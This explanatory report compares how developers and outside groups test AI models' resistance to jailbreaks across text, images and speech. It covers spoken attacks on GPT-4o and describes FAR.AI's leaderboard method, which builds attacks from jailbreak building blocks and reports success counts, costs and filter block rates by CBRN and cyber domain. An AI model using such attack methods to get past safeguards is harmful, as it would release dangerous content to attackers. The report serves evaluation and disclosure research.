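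Outsiders had a harder time testing speech because OpenAI offered no audio interface for developers at the time. *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024) used the ChatGPT phone app instead, which limited the number of requests. It reports that plain requests read aloud did not succeed, and that some attacks that worked when typed failed when spoken. For requests about illegal activity, one attack succeeded 100% of the time when typed and 80% when spoken. Part of this difference may come from converting text to speech, since some typed attacks depend on odd strings of characters that are hard to say aloud.

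A developer who tests only plain requests would also miss the weakness to spoken stories and role plays that JALMBench found in GPT-4o-Audio.

### What the newer cards report

OpenAI tested Astra, released in September 2026, on disallowed requests that combine text and images, and measured the share of safe replies. It reports that Astra generally improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, except for a statistically insignificant decline on hate content. The main text tests instead use difficult conversations based on real use, so comparing the two sets of scores would not show whether Astra is weaker with images than with text.

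The image test has also become rather easy. OpenAI introduced it with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a third-party table of what appear to be scores on the same test, lists scores of 94.6% to 99.5% for GPT-4o in six categories. In OmniSafeBench-MM, one published image attack succeeded against GPT-4o more than half the time. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's test measures whether the model handles disallowed requests safely, while the attack disguises those requests. However, the test scores alone would make GPT-4o seem nearly immune.

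OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks with its production safeguards switched off. One test uses fixed prompts on biological risks, violence and cybersecurity that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models were bound to do badly on these prompts, so the gap between them and Astra overstates the progress. Another test, in which attackers adapt over several turns, provides better evidence because OpenAI kept these attackers out of training. Astra passes that test only if it resists all *n* attempts. OpenAI's description of these tests doesn't mention images.

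Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) covers a model that takes text, images, audio and video. It reports the text and image safety results as changes from Gemini 3 Pro. These figures can't show which modality is safer, because a three-point gain with images could mean a rise from 95% to 98% or from 60% to 63%. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Audio separately, so any difference between their results could come from the product as well as the modality.

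Anthropic summarises its safeguard tests for Opus 4.8 by subject, such as child safety and mental health, and finds that it generally does as well as Opus 4.7 or better. The older tests have little room left to show improvement. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an earlier card, calls the test of plainly harmful requests saturated, with a score of 99.78%, or about two failures in every 1,000 requests. If the failure rate doubled when the same requests arrived as pictures, the expected number would be about four, a difference that chance could easily produce.

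### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI criticizes developers for usually comparing a model with its own predecessor, which shows whether the model improved but not whether it is secure. FAR.AI instead runs the same attacks on several companies' products. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the results from June and July 2026.

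The test used 1,500 attacks built from 67 jailbreak building blocks, most of them from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The harmful requests cover five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each.

A universal jailbreak is an attack that succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then tried those that worked at least half the time on 24 more. It ran only the attacks that passed this second round on all 72.

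| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, so the technical report doesn't support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on the model in every domain. The security vendor F5 Labs (2026) also found a wide spread on its own index that July, from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3.

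#### Where the cost figures come from

The average cost is what the team spent on a system divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the team found. This makes an attack with many near-copies look cheaper than it is, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find one, after discounting similar attacks. In their estimate, the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and confirms the rest on about 100.

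Neither calculation works when the search finds nothing, so the team asks how common universal jailbreaks could be without any turning up. If a share *p* of the attacks were universal, the chance of missing them all in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. At that share, an attacker would need to try 333 candidates on average to find a universal jailbreak, at an estimated average cost of $14,200. Some would spend less, since about one in four would find one within the first 100 candidates.

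The same $14,200 appears in all twelve combinations of system and domain where random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. This figure is the limit of what the test could measure, so it doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is the safer product.

#### Filter or model?

The report also records how often each provider blocked a plain harmful request before the model generated anything. The table shows these rates as percentages averaged over the two sets of requests, along with the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak for each of the two weaker systems.

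| Domain | Claude Fable 5, blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Grok 4.5, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100 | 1 | 1 | 39 | $307 | $102 |
| Biological | 100 | 90 | 99 | 82 | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100 | 11 | 0 | 6 | $393 | $136 |
| Explosives | 100 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $316 | $164 |
| Cyber | 100 | 88 | 0 | 0 | $581 | $206 |

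Random search found no universal jailbreak for Gemini or Grok in biology, the only domain where their providers block most plain requests. The providers' filters are a likely reason, because an attack must get past them to reach the required 75% success rate. Errors by the automated grader may have contributed. It missed a third of the harmful biology replies in a sample that people checked, so an attack that always worked could score only about 67%. But ten expert attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach 75% in biology, so grader errors are unlikely to be the only reason.

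None of the plain requests reached Claude Fable 5 itself, so its perfect record is a good result for the product but weak evidence about the model's own refusals. The chemistry results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because the provider let nearly every plain request through and the search still found nothing. Either the model refused or a later check caught the reply.

#### Pictures in the test

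The leaderboard mostly tests text. The building blocks for its attacks include converting text to typographic images, and each attack uses at most one such conversion or encoding. Timm and colleagues don't report separate results for attacks that use images, and they don't mention audio in their description of the building blocks. The ranking therefore can't show whether any of the four products is weaker with images, or how well they resist spoken attacks.

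Part of the answer is probably already in the data. For the random attacks, the team calculated how much each building block changed the success rate, but published the figures without naming the blocks. Identifying only the figure for typographic images would reveal little to attackers. That figure would also be more useful than a count of universal jailbreaks by modality, because an attack that worked on 60% of requests as images and on none as text would add nothing to either modality's count.

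### Access and independence

Unlike outsiders, a developer can switch off the filters, test a voice model before release, and draw on real conversations. It could therefore send the same difficult requests as text, images and speech, with and without safeguards, to measure how much of the system's robustness comes from the model itself. OpenAI did part of this for speech in 2024.

The developer also decides what to publish. In 2025, Fortune reported that Google planned a fuller safety report only "once per model family", and that OpenAI had released no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model frontier. OpenAI cautions that scores from its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, since its policies, graders and test sets change. Outsiders can use the same policies, graders and test sets to compare models from different companies. One such comparison,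 *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), concludes that safety varies with modality, language and evaluation method.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, points out that outsiders who probe for harmful output break developers' usage policies, that legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks, and that confidentiality agreements can prevent researchers from publishing their findings. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, so the group is not fully independent of the companies it ranks. It also showed them the full report before publication so that they could correct errors. It still reported poor results for Google and SpaceXAI, which suggests that these ties did not make it reluctant to criticize developers.

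Government institutes may be able to combine a developer's access with an outsider's independence. The UK's AI Security Institute has evaluated GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but the evaluations that FAR.AI cites measure the models' cybersecurity capabilities, not whether they still refuse harmful requests given as images or audio.
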